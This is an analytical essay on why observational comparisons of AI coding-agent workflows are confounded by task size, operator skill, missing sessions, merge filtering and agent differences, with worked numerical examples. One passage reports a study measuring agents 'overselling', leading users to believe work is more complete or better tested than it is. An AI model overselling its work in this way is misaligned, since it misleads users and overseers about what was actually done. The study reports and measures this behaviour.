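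| | Structured | Unstructured | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Large tasks only | 66% | 54% | +12 |
| Small tasks only | 86% | 74% | +12 |

The unadjusted difference happens to be correct. Adjusting for size produces a 12-point benefit that doesn't exist, because among tasks of the same size, the structured ones are clearer. This mistake is easy to make with agent logs because they show a task's size more plainly than its clarity.

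Agarwal and colleagues also report that each participant set their own threshold for writing a specification, and that nobody described a team-wide rule. This helps with overlap, because two developers may handle the same medium-sized task differently. But an analyst who relies on such cases is comparing the developers as well as their workflows.

Code review has the same problem as specifications. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) finds that maintainers are less likely to merge an agent's pull request if it has had more review activity. Reviewers may spend more time on changes they doubt, and the review itself probably doesn't make the code worse. But human-written pull requests are more likely to be merged if they have had more review activity, so reviewers' doubts can't fully explain how review and merging are related.

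### A twentyfold gap in tokens

One practitioner's analysis, *Naive practice-effectiveness split is size-confounded*, shows how much task size can distort a comparison. It uses the practitioner's own log-analysis tool, ai-agents-metrics, to compare 88 Claude Code threads from a single developer's history. A thread is a main session plus the sessions of any subagents that the main agent starts to do part of the work.

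The 18 threads with code review used a median of 50 million tokens, while the 70 without it used 2.5 million. The reviewed threads also lasted a median of 7.6 hours, compared with 22 minutes for the others. Review can't plausibly have caused most of these differences. If a user only asks what an error message means, the thread produces no code to review, so it always ends up in the group without review.

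The author then repeated the analysis on 160 threads, this time comparing threads with a similar number of messages.

| Messages in the thread | Threads with a practice | Threads without | Median tokens, with | Median tokens, without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 | 9 | 35 | 1.1 million | 0.4 million | 2.9 |
| 21–50 | 10 | 31 | 6.6 million | 2.6 million | 2.5 |
| 51–100 | 7 | 17 | 20.0 million | 7.9 million | 2.5 |
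| 101–200 | 10 | 21 | 43.3 million | 18.8 million | 2.3 |
| Over 200 | 10 | 10 | 115.3 million | 102.2 million | 1.1 |

The ratio is about 2.5 in most groups and 1.1 for the longest threads, although that figure comes from only 20 threads. The author concludes that most of the original gap came from task size.

That is probably right, but the fall from 20 to 2.5 exaggerates how much size explains, because the first analysis covers code review and the second covers any "practice", meaning any recorded use of a subagent or a skill. ai-agents-metrics' *What AI-coding practices actually fire in a real agent history* counts 46 threads with a practice, only 18 of which included code review. Exploring the code was the most common practice. If longer threads generally use more tokens, the table implies a median of about 20 million tokens for all threads with a practice and somewhat more than 2.6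 million for those without. The ratio for any practice was therefore probably below 8 before grouping.

The larger set may also mix two products. According to ai-agents-metrics' *100% of Claude “retries” are subagent spawns, not user retries*, the 160 threads consist of 88 from Claude Code and 72 from Codex, which had no subagents, though another post describes all 160 as Claude Code threads. If the first description is right, most or all of the Codex threads probably belong to the group without a practice, and part of the remaining gap may be a difference between the products. The message counts may not be comparable either. ai-agents-metrics' *role='user' is mostly not human-typed* shows that Claude Code records tool output as user messages, while Codex records it separately.

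Still, a ratio of about 2.5 is believable. Agarwal and colleagues quote a team that found spec-driven development used two to three times as many tokens as direct prompting, though the team couldn't show that the code was any better.

### Adjusting for something the workflow changes

Grouping threads by their number of messages is also a problem because review adds messages. The reviewer reports defects, the agent fixes them, and the tests run again. *Ten Rules for Conducting Retrospective Pharmacoepidemiological Analyses* requires that a confounder not be an effect of the treatment, which here is review, so the number of messages does not qualify.

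Suppose every message uses 100,000 tokens and review adds 30 messages to a thread. A task that takes 40 messages and 4 million tokens without review then takes 70 messages and 7 million tokens with it, so review raises token use by 75%. An analyst who groups threads by message count will compare the reviewed thread with an unreviewed one of 70 messages, which also used 7 million tokens, so review will appear to have no effect on token use.

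The same grouping would make review look more effective than it is in a comparison of success rates. The reviewed thread started as a 40-message task and the unreviewed one as a 70-message task. The smaller task is more likely to succeed even if the review finds nothing.

Analysts should therefore measure size before the developer chooses a workflow. For code review, they could count the changed lines just before the review begins. For a specification, they would need an earlier measure, such as the developer's first request or an estimate of how many files the change will affect. They should not use lines of code in the finished feature, because a specification can change what the developer decides to build.

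Comparing messages within the same thread avoids differences between tasks, and in this history it reverses the result. ai-agents-metrics reports that in 28 threads, messages far from a practice used about twice as many tokens as messages soon after one (median ratio 2.05, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 2.47). Both findings may be correct, because a subagent can read many files and return a short summary. Later messages in the main session then use fewer tokens, while the subagent's own work adds to the thread's total. But the timing of a practice isn't random. As the author acknowledges, the developer may have used subagents when the conversation was about to get simpler anyway.

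These ratios compare token use, so they don't show whether review improved the code. The ai-agents-metrics post on file rework comes closer by checking whether a later thread edited the same files within 30 days. Among threads that edited files, this happened after 56% of the 18 reviewed threads and 62% of the 48 unreviewed threads. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −34 to +20 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. A later edit may also be new work on the same file rather than a correction.

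By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of distinguishing 56% from 62% requires about 1,000 threads in each group. One developer is unlikely to produce that many while the models and the work stay the same. The author suggests that a much smaller sample, three to five times the current one, would be enough to detect a difference of this size.

### Configuration files in 509 repositories

*A Few Pages of Markdown* has far more data and measures the code itself. It introduces the Repository AI Maturity Profile (RAMP), which classifies repositories by the agent configuration files they contain.

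| Level | What the repository contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | No configuration for agents |
| 2 | Rules, settings, coding standards or design documents |
| 3 | Named agents, reusable commands or skills |
| 4 | Workflows that coordinate several agents |

RAMP assigns a repository the highest level for which it has at least one file. It therefore measures how prepared a repository is for agents, not how established its code and working practices are. Because it checks only whether files exist, a forgotten placeholder counts as much as a carefully maintained document.

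The study classifies 509 repositories from the earlier agent-adoption panel, 236 at Level 1 and 273 at higher levels. It separately estimates the effect of adopting agents for each group, using the same control repositories for both. The main comparison covers projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, 214 at Level 1 and 182 at higher levels.

| Change after adopting agents | Without configuration | With configuration |
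|---|---|---|
| Code complexity | +53% | +27% |
| Warnings from automatic checks | +24% | +14% |
| Commits | +38% | +28% |
| Lines added | +48% | +69% |

Complexity rose about twice as much in projects without configuration. If a few pages of rules caused that difference, writing them would protect code quality with very little effort.

However, the gap could easily be due to chance. The study estimates effects on a logarithmic scale, where the increase in complexity is 0.423 without configuration (standard error 0.118) and 0.236 with it (standard error 0.077). If the two estimates are independent, the gap divided by its standard error is

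z = (0.423 − 0.236) / √(0.118² + 0.077²) = 0.187 / 0.141 ≈ 1.3.

Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. The same calculation for warnings gives a z of only 0.8. Both results are approximate because the two groups share their controls. Chance differences in the controls push both groups' estimates in the same direction, so the true standard error of the gap is probably somewhat smaller than the calculated one. But the complexity gap would reach the usual threshold of z = 1.96 only if the two complexity estimates had a correlation of about 0.6. That seems high, because there were about three times as many controls as repositories in either group, so the controls should contribute only a modest part of the uncertainty.

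Timing is a more serious problem. The study assigned levels based on the files present in November 2025, the end of the study period. Only 3.8% of the configured repositories in the main comparison, about seven of the 182, had a configuration file before the month they adopted agents. Nearly all the others added one when they adopted agents or later, when complexity may already have changed. The study defends using a late snapshot by showing that, in a separate sample of company repositories, 73.8% of configuration files never changed after their first commit. This suggests that the files stay in place once written, but it doesn't show that they existed when the repositories adopted agents.

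*A Few Pages of Markdown* acknowledges that some teams may have written configuration because their code was getting worse, and argues that this would make the true gap larger than the reported one. The argument is sound for those teams, because their choice puts troubled projects in the configured group. But a team whose first months with agents go well may also invest in configuring them, while a struggling team may never get round to it or may stop using agents. The configured group would then contain the projects that were already doing better, which would make the reported gap too large, and nobody knows which pattern is more common.

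The configured projects were also more established, though similar in age to the others. They had a median of 389 pull requests and 174 stars (a rough measure of GitHub popularity), compared with 87 and 55. Difference-in-differences removes lasting differences in projects' level of complexity, but not differences in how they respond to agents. An established project may have better tests and stricter reviewers, which would limit the damage from agents with or without a rules file.

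Measuring growth in percentages could also create a gap between small and large projects. If agents add 1,000 points of complexity, the total rises by 50% in a project that started with 2,000 and by 25% in one that started with 4,000. If the configured projects started with about twice as much code, similar additions could produce a difference like the one in the study.

The study mentions engineering discipline, heavier use of agents and more capable models as other possible explanations, and describes its findings as hypothesis-generating. Its conclusion is worded less carefully, stating that the decline in quality "falls almost entirely on repositories that commit no configuration at all", even though the study estimates a statistically significant 27% rise in complexity for configured repositories.

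The study is weak evidence that a rules file would keep complexity down, though a file takes so little effort to write that a team might reasonably write one anyway. The controlled tests of AGENTS.md files don't resolve the question, because they measured success on single tasks and not the gradual growth of complexity. A better observational study would classify projects by the files they had when they adopted agents and count only later changes in complexity. This panel is too small for that, with seven such projects in the main comparison. A company with many repositories could instead add a standard file to a random half of them before introducing agents.

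### Task types and repositories

Results depend on the type of task as well as its size. In *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,156 pull requests from five agents, from December 2024 to July 2025. Maintainers accepted 84.0% of chores (routine maintenance), 82.1% of documentation changes, 66.1% of new features, 66.0% of bug fixes and 55.4% of performance improvements.

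Whether this biases a comparison of workflows depends on which types of task each workflow is used for. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 82% of specifications in their sample of public repositories describe new features. Suppose a team's structured work is 80% features and 20% documentation, and its unstructured work is the reverse. At these acceptance rates, 69% of the structured work and 79% of the unstructured work would be accepted, even if the workflow had no effect. But if the team writes specifications for features and prompts directly for bug fixes, the type of task makes almost no difference, because features and bug fixes have nearly equal acceptance rates.

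Pinna and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call task type a dominant factor. Acceptance rates differ by 29 percentage points between the best and worst task types, but by 37 points between agents on bug fixes alone, from 45.6% for Devin to 83.0% for Codex. Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of success. Maintainers may review documentation less strictly than code, as Pinna and colleagues point out, and a merged change can still contain bugs.

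The repository that receives a change matters too. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, studied how long agents' pull requests waited before someone merged or closed them. Russo adjusted for the type and size of the change, the agent, and the repository's popularity, language, activity, size and age, and found that 39% of the remaining variation in waiting time was between repositories. The share was about 23% for whether maintainers rejected a pull request, but that figure comes from a different kind of model, so the two aren't directly comparable.

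Obvious measures of project maturity explained little of the difference between repositories. Adjusting for codebase size and repository age removed less than 1% of the differences in waiting time and about 9% of those in rejection. In a related comparison, the presence of a context file such as AGENTS.md also explained almost nothing. Other features of the repositories still matter, perhaps unwritten review rules or who has permission to merge. Analysts therefore can't assume that adjusting for size and age accounts for project maturity.

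Results from the same repository also resemble each other, so a large number of pull requests can provide little information. Suppose an analyst studies waiting times for 200 pull requests, 20 from each of ten repositories, and each repository uses only one workflow. The formula for randomising teams also applies here. With a correlation of 0.39 within repositories, each pull request counts for 1/(1 + 19 × 0.39), or about 0.12, of an independent one, so the 200 provide about as much information as 24 independent pull requests.

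Comparing workflows within the same repository avoids both problems, but it requires repositories that use more than one workflow. Russo found this limiting even when comparing agents, since 285 of the 392 repositories had pull requests from only one of the five products. The most useful data on workflows would come from projects where developers write a specification for some tasks but not for others of the same type.

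## Does operator skill explain the differences?

Even when two tasks from the same project look alike, the person who writes a specification for one may be more skilled than the person who prompts an agent directly for the other. Skill is therefore a confounder, like task size.

Skill can mean general expertise, such as programming ability. It can also mean knowledge of a particular project, or familiarity with agents, such as knowing how much to ask for at once. These don't always go together. For example, a developer who wrote most of a project may never have used an agent.

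Skill can also change how much a workflow helps. A specification helps more when its author knows the project's requirements, such as leaving cancelled invoices out of an export. Suppose specifications raise the success rate by 12 percentage points for people who know the project and by 2 points for newcomers. A company that studies only experienced staff and then requires specifications from new staff would expect a gain of 12 points but get 2.

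### How expertise shows in a session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude read each transcript, rated the user's expertise at that task, and judged whether the session succeeded. A "verified" success needed hard evidence such as passing tests. Among sessions with similar work, 15% of novices' sessions were verified successes, compared with 28–33% for users with at least intermediate expertise. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

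Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs had a verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for other people. An analyst who adjusts for job title will therefore miss most of the skill differences that matter.

A weakness of the expertise ratings is that they come from the same transcripts as the outcomes. Frequent corrections from Claude count as one sign of a novice, so a session that goes badly for some other reason could make a competent person look inexperienced. Precise directions count as one sign of an expert, but a specification also provides them, so adjusting for the rating would remove part of the workflow's own effect. Rating operators on their earlier sessions with similar tasks would be safer.

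*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) measured expertise before the work began. Twenty professionals had the same agent and 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute for that outcome. Without guidance, the agent built the substitute from the same variables it then used for prediction, which produced high but meaningless accuracy.

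Experts broke the problem into parts and questioned the agent's method more often than novices did. They scored 51% on questions about their own solution, against 22% for novices. But only 2 of the 8 experts finished a working analysis with example outputs, compared with 6 of the 12 novices. Skill can therefore bias a comparison in either direction. If experts prefer a structured workflow, it could look worse when judged by finished work and better when judged by understanding. With so few participants, these gaps could be due to chance; the 29-point gap in understanding has a standard error of about 17 points.

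Participants who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results, but their results were no better than other participants'. If operators who trust AI more also prefer unstructured prompting, a survey of satisfaction with their work will favour unstructured prompting even if it produces no better results.

Expertise doesn't guarantee independent judgement either. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. This suggests that part of what looks like an operator's judgement may come from the agent. It doesn't show that experts miss errors, because neither option was wrong.

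### Volunteers and people chosen at random

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that included both people who had chosen to use agents and people who received access at random. The trial varied access to an agent rather than the workflow, but workflow comparisons have the same self-selection problem when a company's keenest developers are the first to write specifications.

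*Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code* (Faisal, 2026) describes a study of 1,208 quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada. The researchers separately followed the 248 who already used coding agents. They randomly assigned 400 of the other 960 to receive two months of free access to Claude Code and the remaining 560 to a control group. *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다* (송, 2026), a Korean news report, adds that they assigned whole departments together. MIT's business school paid for the study. Anthropic supplied the accounts and employs one of the three researchers, and a second took a paid position there during the study.

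| Compared with the control group after six months | Given access at random | Already using agents |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical projects started | +14% | +24% |
| Papers submitted or posted | +3.5% (95% confidence interval −6.4% to +14.5%) | +27% |
| Quality of papers, graded by Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.02 standard deviations | +0.28 standard deviations |

The researchers interpret the existing users' lead as evidence that more productive people adopt agents sooner. This interpretation fits Anthropic's survey at the start of the study, in which researchers at top universities were 40% more likely than others to use agents.

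However, subtracting 3.5 from 27 doesn't give the selection bias, because many people with free access made little use of it and many in the control group got agents for themselves. According to 송, 46% of the group with free access and 27% of the control group used agents regularly after six months, a gap of only 19 percentage points. If regular use caused the 27% difference in the number of papers, we would expect access to raise the number by about 0.19 × 27, or 5%. That is close to the 3.5% in the trial, so the result for papers is compatible with no selection.

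The gap in use was probably wider during the two free months. Even if access had turned half the group into regular users, though, the expected increase would be 13.5%, still inside the confidence interval. The same calculation for projects gives an expected increase of about 5%, well below the 14% in the trial. Greater use during the free months could explain the difference. So could self-reporting, because people with a new tool may be quicker to call an idea a project.

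The two comparisons differ in other ways too:

- **Length of use.** Existing users could submit papers from projects that they had begun with an agent before the trial. The others had at most six months to turn a new project into a paper.
- **Kind of use.** Existing users applied AI more widely across all stages of research, while the extra use in the group given access was mostly for coding, managing and analysing data, checking results and making revisions. Among researchers without agents, 56% said that obtaining data held them back and 49% said the same of writing, but only 34% named data cleaning and coding.
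- **Population.** Agents may help the people who seek them out more than they help others. In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, access raised the number of papers by 23.6% among people who had spent more time coding than writing.
- **Missing answers.** Only 70% of existing users answered the final survey, against 79% of the control group. If the less productive ones dropped out, their lead is exaggerated.

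Selection probably accounts for some of the existing users' lead, but the trial can't measure how much. A company could measure it for a workflow by asking for volunteers and having a random half wait three months to start. During those months, comparing the two halves would give the workflow's effect on volunteers, and comparing the waiting half with people who didn't volunteer would show how far ahead volunteers were without the workflow.

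### Comparing operators with themselves

Without a trial, an analyst can compare each operator's structured sessions with the same operator's unstructured ones. The usual model is

Y = operator effect + b × structured + task terms + error.

Y is the outcome of a session, and "structured" is 1 for a structured session and 0 otherwise. The operator effect is each person's usual level of success, the task terms adjust for measured features of the task, and b is the estimated effect of the workflow.

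Suppose structure has no effect. A skilled operator succeeds on 85% of tasks and uses structure for 80 of 100, while a less skilled one succeeds on 60% and uses it for 20 of 100. Together they succeed in 80% of structured sessions and 65% of unstructured ones, so structure falsely appears to add 15 points. Each operator succeeds equally often with and without structure, so the model correctly gives b = 0.

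Operators who always use the same workflow don't contribute to b. Without task terms, someone who uses structure in a share p of n sessions gets a weight of n × p × (1 − p). The weight is 25 for a person who splits 100 sessions evenly and 4.75 for one who uses structure in only five of 100. The estimate therefore mostly describes people who use both workflows often.

*AI Coding Tools Attract Top Performers* (Harding, 2026) is about AI use rather than workflows, but it shows how much the result can change when developers are compared with their own earlier output. Harding runs GitClear, which sells software for measuring developers' output. In late 2025, regular AI users produced 4.2 times as much as non-users, on a measure that combines commits with lasting changes to the code. The regular users' output was only 25% higher than it had been a year earlier, so most of the gap existed before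 that increase. LeadDev reports that lasting code changes alone rose 12% for regular users and fell about 2% for non-users, a difference of 14 percentage points.

These increases may still be too high. GitClear sorted developers by how much AI they used in a given week, and Harding acknowledges that developers use more AI in weeks when they are working intensively. An intensive week may therefore have been compared with an ordinary one in 2024. The operator effect can't correct for this because it only removes what stays the same about a person. Nor could it correct for the way a developer might write specifications on quiet mornings and prompt directly when tired, or save specifications for certain kinds of task.

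A person's skill also varies from one area to another. Anthropic's study of sessions gives the example of a senior engineer who is a beginner in the programming language Rust. If that engineer writes specifications only for work in familiar languages, the model's estimate of the effect of specifications will include the effect of the engineer's knowledge of those languages. An analyst with enough data could estimate a separate effect for each operator in each project or language.

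The model also assumes that b is the same for everyone. One reanalysis of METR's second trial, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, relaxed the corresponding assumption about access to AI:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + u(i) + v(i)·AI + error.

As in METR's first analysis, T is the time a task took and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The term u(i) captures how slow developer i is in general, and v(i) captures how far AI's effect on that developer differs from the average. The average speedup was 7% and the highest for any developer was 25%. Individual estimates are very uncertain because there were only about 14 tasks per developer, so the method pulls them towards the average. The reanalysis didn't test whether experience explained the variation. If the benefit of structure varies this much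 between people, b will depend heavily on who happens to switch.

### When learning looks like a workflow effect

People often start by prompting an agent directly and adopt a structured workflow later, when they also have more practice. For example, an operator might succeed on 60%, 66% and 72% of tasks in the first three months with an agent, then on 75% in each of the next nine. If the operator starts writing specifications in the fourth month and they have no effect, the within-operator model still estimates a benefit of 9 percentage points, because the average success rate is 66% before the change and 75% after it.

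Adding a straight-line time trend to the model barely helps. The estimate is still about 8 points, because this operator learned quickly at first and then levelled off, which a straight line can't represent.

Changes over time can be large. In Anthropic's Claude Code data, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026. Practice, better models and changes in who used the product could all have contributed. An operator who started using specifications in January might easily have attributed the decline to them.

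A better solution is difference-in-differences, with controls who have the same amount of practice but still prompt directly. If the controls also improve from 66% to 75%, the estimate is correctly zero. Awan used control developers for a similar reason. The method fails if people who adopt structure also learn faster, as enthusiasts might.

Operators who alternate between workflows give stronger evidence, especially if each task is randomly assigned to a workflow. Practice then improves both sets of sessions about equally. But using the structured workflow may itself improve operators' skills. After three months of writing specifications, an operator may put the important details into a one-line prompt out of habit. The unstructured sessions would then improve too, and the comparison would miss that part of the structured workflow's benefit. To measure it, a company would have to randomly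 assign each operator to one workflow and follow them all for several months.

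## Which sessions reach the dataset?

Even when the tasks and operators are alike, a comparison of workflows will be wrong if one workflow's failures go missing from the data more often than the other's. A session can go missing because the operator doesn't share it, the software deletes the log, the developer never commits the work, a maintainer refuses to merge the work, or the analyst filters out the session.

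### From first request to commit

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) is a public collection of real coding sessions. By September 2026 it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, three times as many sessions as in April. The developers opted in by installing Entire, an open-source tool that stores agent sessions alongside the code. They are therefore early adopters working in public, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. Developers can also keep embarrassing sessions out of such a collection, much as METR's developers withheld tasks from its trial.

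A session enters SWE-chat only if the developer has opted in and makes a commit. *The Entire CLI* (Scarlett, 2026) explains that the tool keeps only temporary data until the developer commits, and then writes a permanent record that includes the transcript. If the developer abandons the agent's work entirely, the session never enters the dataset. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes agents look more successful than they are. A language model rated the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. The share of sessions that are abandoned is unknown, but if it were 10% and those sessions deserved a zero, the average across all sessions would be 65.9, and if it were 30%, the average would be 51.2.

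The dataset includes some failures. In 25% of the sessions, a person wrote all the committed code, and in some of these the developer may have thrown away the agent's attempt and started again.

The need for a commit could affect two workflows differently. According to Entire's *Overview*, a commit by the agent also triggers the permanent record. If a structured workflow has the agent commit a specification before writing code, the session stays on record even if the developer later abandons the feature. A failed unstructured session may leave nothing to commit, and therefore no permanent record.

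Researchers can avoid this problem by collecting logs from developers' own machines, as Zhu and colleagues did for TraceLab. But the public version omits the text of messages and tool output to protect privacy, so other researchers can't judge which sessions succeeded.

According to Anthropic's *claude directory*, Claude Code also deletes local transcripts after 30 days by default, and users can stop it from writing them at all. It keeps transcripts from the Claude Desktop app indefinitely unless someone sets a limit. An analyst who gathers a year of logs may therefore get recent terminal sessions and much older desktop ones. Anthropic normally keeps its own copies for 30 days, or for five years if an individual user allows training on them. Even Abdo and Brom, who studied their own projects, had incomplete transcripts.

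*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) uses 14,789 sessions found by searching GitHub for chat histories exported with a tool called SpecStory, plus 5,785 from SWE-chat. A developer who uploads a whole folder of histories may include abandoned sessions that Entire would have lost, so the two sources are probably missing different kinds of sessions.

### Overselling in two collections

Results can differ greatly between collections of sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research lab Transluce, looked for overselling, where an agent leads the user to believe that work is more complete or better tested than it is. A language model judged each transcript, and another model challenged every case that the first called severe. In the final count, 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions (about 86) contained severe overselling, compared with only 0.1% of 3,627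 sessions from Transluce's own work (about four).

Transluce warns that comparisons between models are unreliable because each model worked on a different, non-random subset of the data. The same caution applies to comparing Transluce's collection with SWE-chat, since the two come from different people doing different work. If Transluce's staff used a stricter workflow than the developers in SWE-chat, that would not be enough to credit the workflow with the 18-fold reduction.

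Because SWE-chat relies on commits, its figure could be too high or too low. A developer who believes a false report of success may commit the work, which puts the session in the dataset, while an honest report of failure may lead the developer to drop the work. But a developer who catches a false report may also abandon the work, and then the session is left out.

But missing sessions are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If SWE-chat were missing half of all sessions, and none of those involved severe overselling, the rate would still be 0.9%. Getting down to 0.1% would take 17 such missing sessions for every recorded one. Differences in users, tasks or models probably matter more.

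### Studying only merged work

Many studies include only pull requests that a maintainer merged. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examines how long code from agents and humans lasts before someone changes it. The researchers ran 88 versions of the analysis to test how much their measurement choices mattered, but all used the same 2,802 merged requests. They had little choice, because code that nobody merges can't last in a project. But an earlier study they cite found that unmerged agent requests change more code and fail automatic checks more often, so merged requests are an unusually successful sample.

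Looking only at merged code can create the same collider bias as looking only at recorded sessions, because merging may depend on both the workflow and the quality of the code.

Suppose a workflow that adds a specification to each pull request has no effect on code quality. Developers open 100 pull requests with the workflow and 100 without it, and 40 in each group have a defect. Maintainers merge all the requests without defects. They also merge 20 of the 40 defective requests that come with a specification, because they find it reassuring, but only 10 of the 40 that come without one.

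| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Defective, all requests | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Defective, merged requests | 20 of 80 (25%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

If maintainers trust specified work too easily, an analyst who sees only merged work might wrongly conclude that specifications make agents write worse code. The analyst would need the rejected requests to identify the real problem.

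Maintainers seem to respond to more than the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studies agents' attempts to make programs faster. Merge rates varied with the agent's track record in the repository, but the researchers detected no association between merging and the fix's tests or measurements. When they re-ran 30 merged fixes, nine produced no significant gain or made performance worse. They chose those 30 partly because they were feasible to run, so the share among all merged fixes could be different.

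Some projects also filter changes more strictly than others. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) found that agents' code needed about 6% more maintenance for each 10-percentage-point rise in the share of changes a project merged without review. One possible reason is that reviewers reject the worst code. If teams with structured workflows also review more strictly, their merged code will look better partly because they rejected more code.

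### Filters that analysts choose

Analysts then remove more data, usually for good reasons. Xia and Miller started with 2,860 projects and kept 182. They dropped 2,631 for lacking sustained activity, which required, among other things, at least three months of agent pull requests. That rule suits a study of long-term maintenance, but it excludes projects that tried agents and quickly gave up. A similar rule in a workflow study would exclude teams that disliked the workflow enough to abandon it early.

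Filters can also remove more sessions from some workflows than from others. Baumann and colleagues could clearly link only 47.7% of sessions to particular committed lines, because some sessions span several commits and some commits draw on several sessions. Keeping only the clearly linked sessions might exclude more of them from Infobip's phased workflow, which runs every task in a fresh session, than from a workflow that uses one long chat.

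*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study at Microsoft, counts only pull requests that merge within 28 days. This gives every request the same amount of time to merge, but a workflow with extra rounds of review could look less productive just because its merges take longer.

A filter that suits one purpose can make the data useless for another. *RealSWE* (2026) reduces 5,851 SWE-chat sessions to 718 opening requests, which are good data on how people phrase their tasks but leave out how the sessions ended.

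### Lasting long enough to count as reviewed

Reviews can create the same immortal time bias as approved specifications, because a session counts as reviewed only if it lasts long enough to reach a review.

Suppose 100 sessions start under a workflow that ends with a review, and 100 under a workflow without a review. The review has no effect on success. In each group, 30 sessions fail before the code is ready, and 56 of the remaining 70 succeed.

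| How the analyst groups sessions | With review | Without review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whether a review took place | 56 of 70 (80%) | 56 of 130 (43%) | +37 points |
| By the workflow chosen at the start | 56 of 100 (56%) | 56 of 100 (56%) | 0 |

The useless review appears to add 37 points because the analyst has moved its workflow's 30 early failures into the other group.

The bias is smaller when treatment begins soon after follow-up starts. *Causal thinking for decision making on Electronic Health Records* (2023) describes a hospital study in which this gap was 6.7 hours, while deaths took 40 days to occur. A code review usually comes near the end of the work, so the gap can take up most of a session. At least half of the sessions in TraceLab contain only one request, so if a review requires a second request from the operator, at most half of the sessions could count as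 reviewed.

Researchers who want to know the effect of the review alone can compare only the sessions that reached the point where the code was ready. In the example, 70 sessions in each group reached that point, and 80% of them succeeded in both groups. This comparison works only if the workflows produce equally good code up to that point.

Some ready-made labels also depend on what happened later. Baumann and colleagues call a session "vibe coding" when the agent wrote at least 99% of the committed code. That would include a session in which the developer planned carefully and then had nothing to correct, so the label is a poor substitute for a record of the workflow.

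Labels based on a repository's final files, as in *A Few Pages of Markdown*, have the same problem. *Methodological Harness in Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) dates 3,810 agent rule files and finds that 58.3% appeared after the period covered by the study's sample of agent pull requests.

### Bounds on what is missing

A team that knows how many sessions started can calculate how much the missing ones could affect the comparison. In this invented example, the two workflows are equally good, but the log is missing more of the failed sessions from the unstructured workflow.

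| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions started | 100 | 100 |
| Successes, all recorded | 60 | 60 |
| Failures in the log | 35 | 10 |
| Failures missing from the log | 5 | 30 |
| Success rate in the log | 60 of 95 (63%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
| Lowest possible success rate | 60% | 60% |
| Highest possible success rate | 65% | 90% |

The log makes structure look 23 points worse. An analyst who has only the log and the number of starts doesn't know that the missing sessions failed, but can work out the extremes. With N sessions started, S recorded successes and M missing sessions,

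S/N ≤ true success rate ≤ (S + M)/N.

The lower limit applies if every missing session failed, and the upper limit applies if every one succeeded. The effect of structure is therefore between 60 − 90 = −30 points and 65 − 60 = +5 points. These are called worst-case bounds because they require no assumption about why the sessions are missing. They don't account for chance. Even with no missing sessions, a comparison of this size would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

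The range is 35 points wide, which is the sum of the two loss rates, 30% and 5%. The team can't use it to choose a workflow, but it does show that they can't treat the 23-point gap as a finding. If half of each workflow's sessions were missing, the range would be 100 points wide and the log would be almost useless for comparing them.

Assumptions can narrow the range a little. If the missing sessions succeeded no more often than the recorded ones, the effect is between −26 and +3 points. Tracing the missing sessions can narrow the range much more. If the team confirms with its developers that 27 of the 30 missing unstructured sessions failed, the range shrinks to between −3 and +5 points.

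None of this is possible for SWE-chat, because nobody knows how many sessions the developers in the dataset started. A team can avoid that problem by logging every session when it starts. The software could record the time, operator, project and chosen workflow at the first request, before anyone knows how the session will go. Entire already stores temporary data before a commit, so a similar tool could keep this record even when it discards the transcript.

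The team should then report, for each workflow, how many sessions started, left a log, led to a commit, led to a merge and passed the analyst's filters. In the example, reporting only the overall loss of 17.5%, which might seem tolerable, would hide that one workflow lost six times as many sessions as the other.

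## Do the model and the product version explain the differences?

Pinna and colleagues found that maintainers accept some agents' pull requests much more often than others'. These differences can hide a workflow's effect if people who use the workflow also tend to use a particular agent. The same problem can arise within a single product, because its maker keeps changing the model and the software around it.

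### Human co-authors on agents' pull requests

Many agents add a co-author line to their commits. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treated this line as a sign that a person had worked with the agent. Among 33,596 pull requests from five agents, maintainers merged 53.8% of those with the line and 79.8% of those without it, so human involvement appeared to lower the chance of a merge. The figures look very different when broken down by agent.

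| Agent | Share of all requests | Share with the label | Merged, with label | Merged, without | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 |
| Copilot | 14.8% | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
| Devin | 14.4% | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
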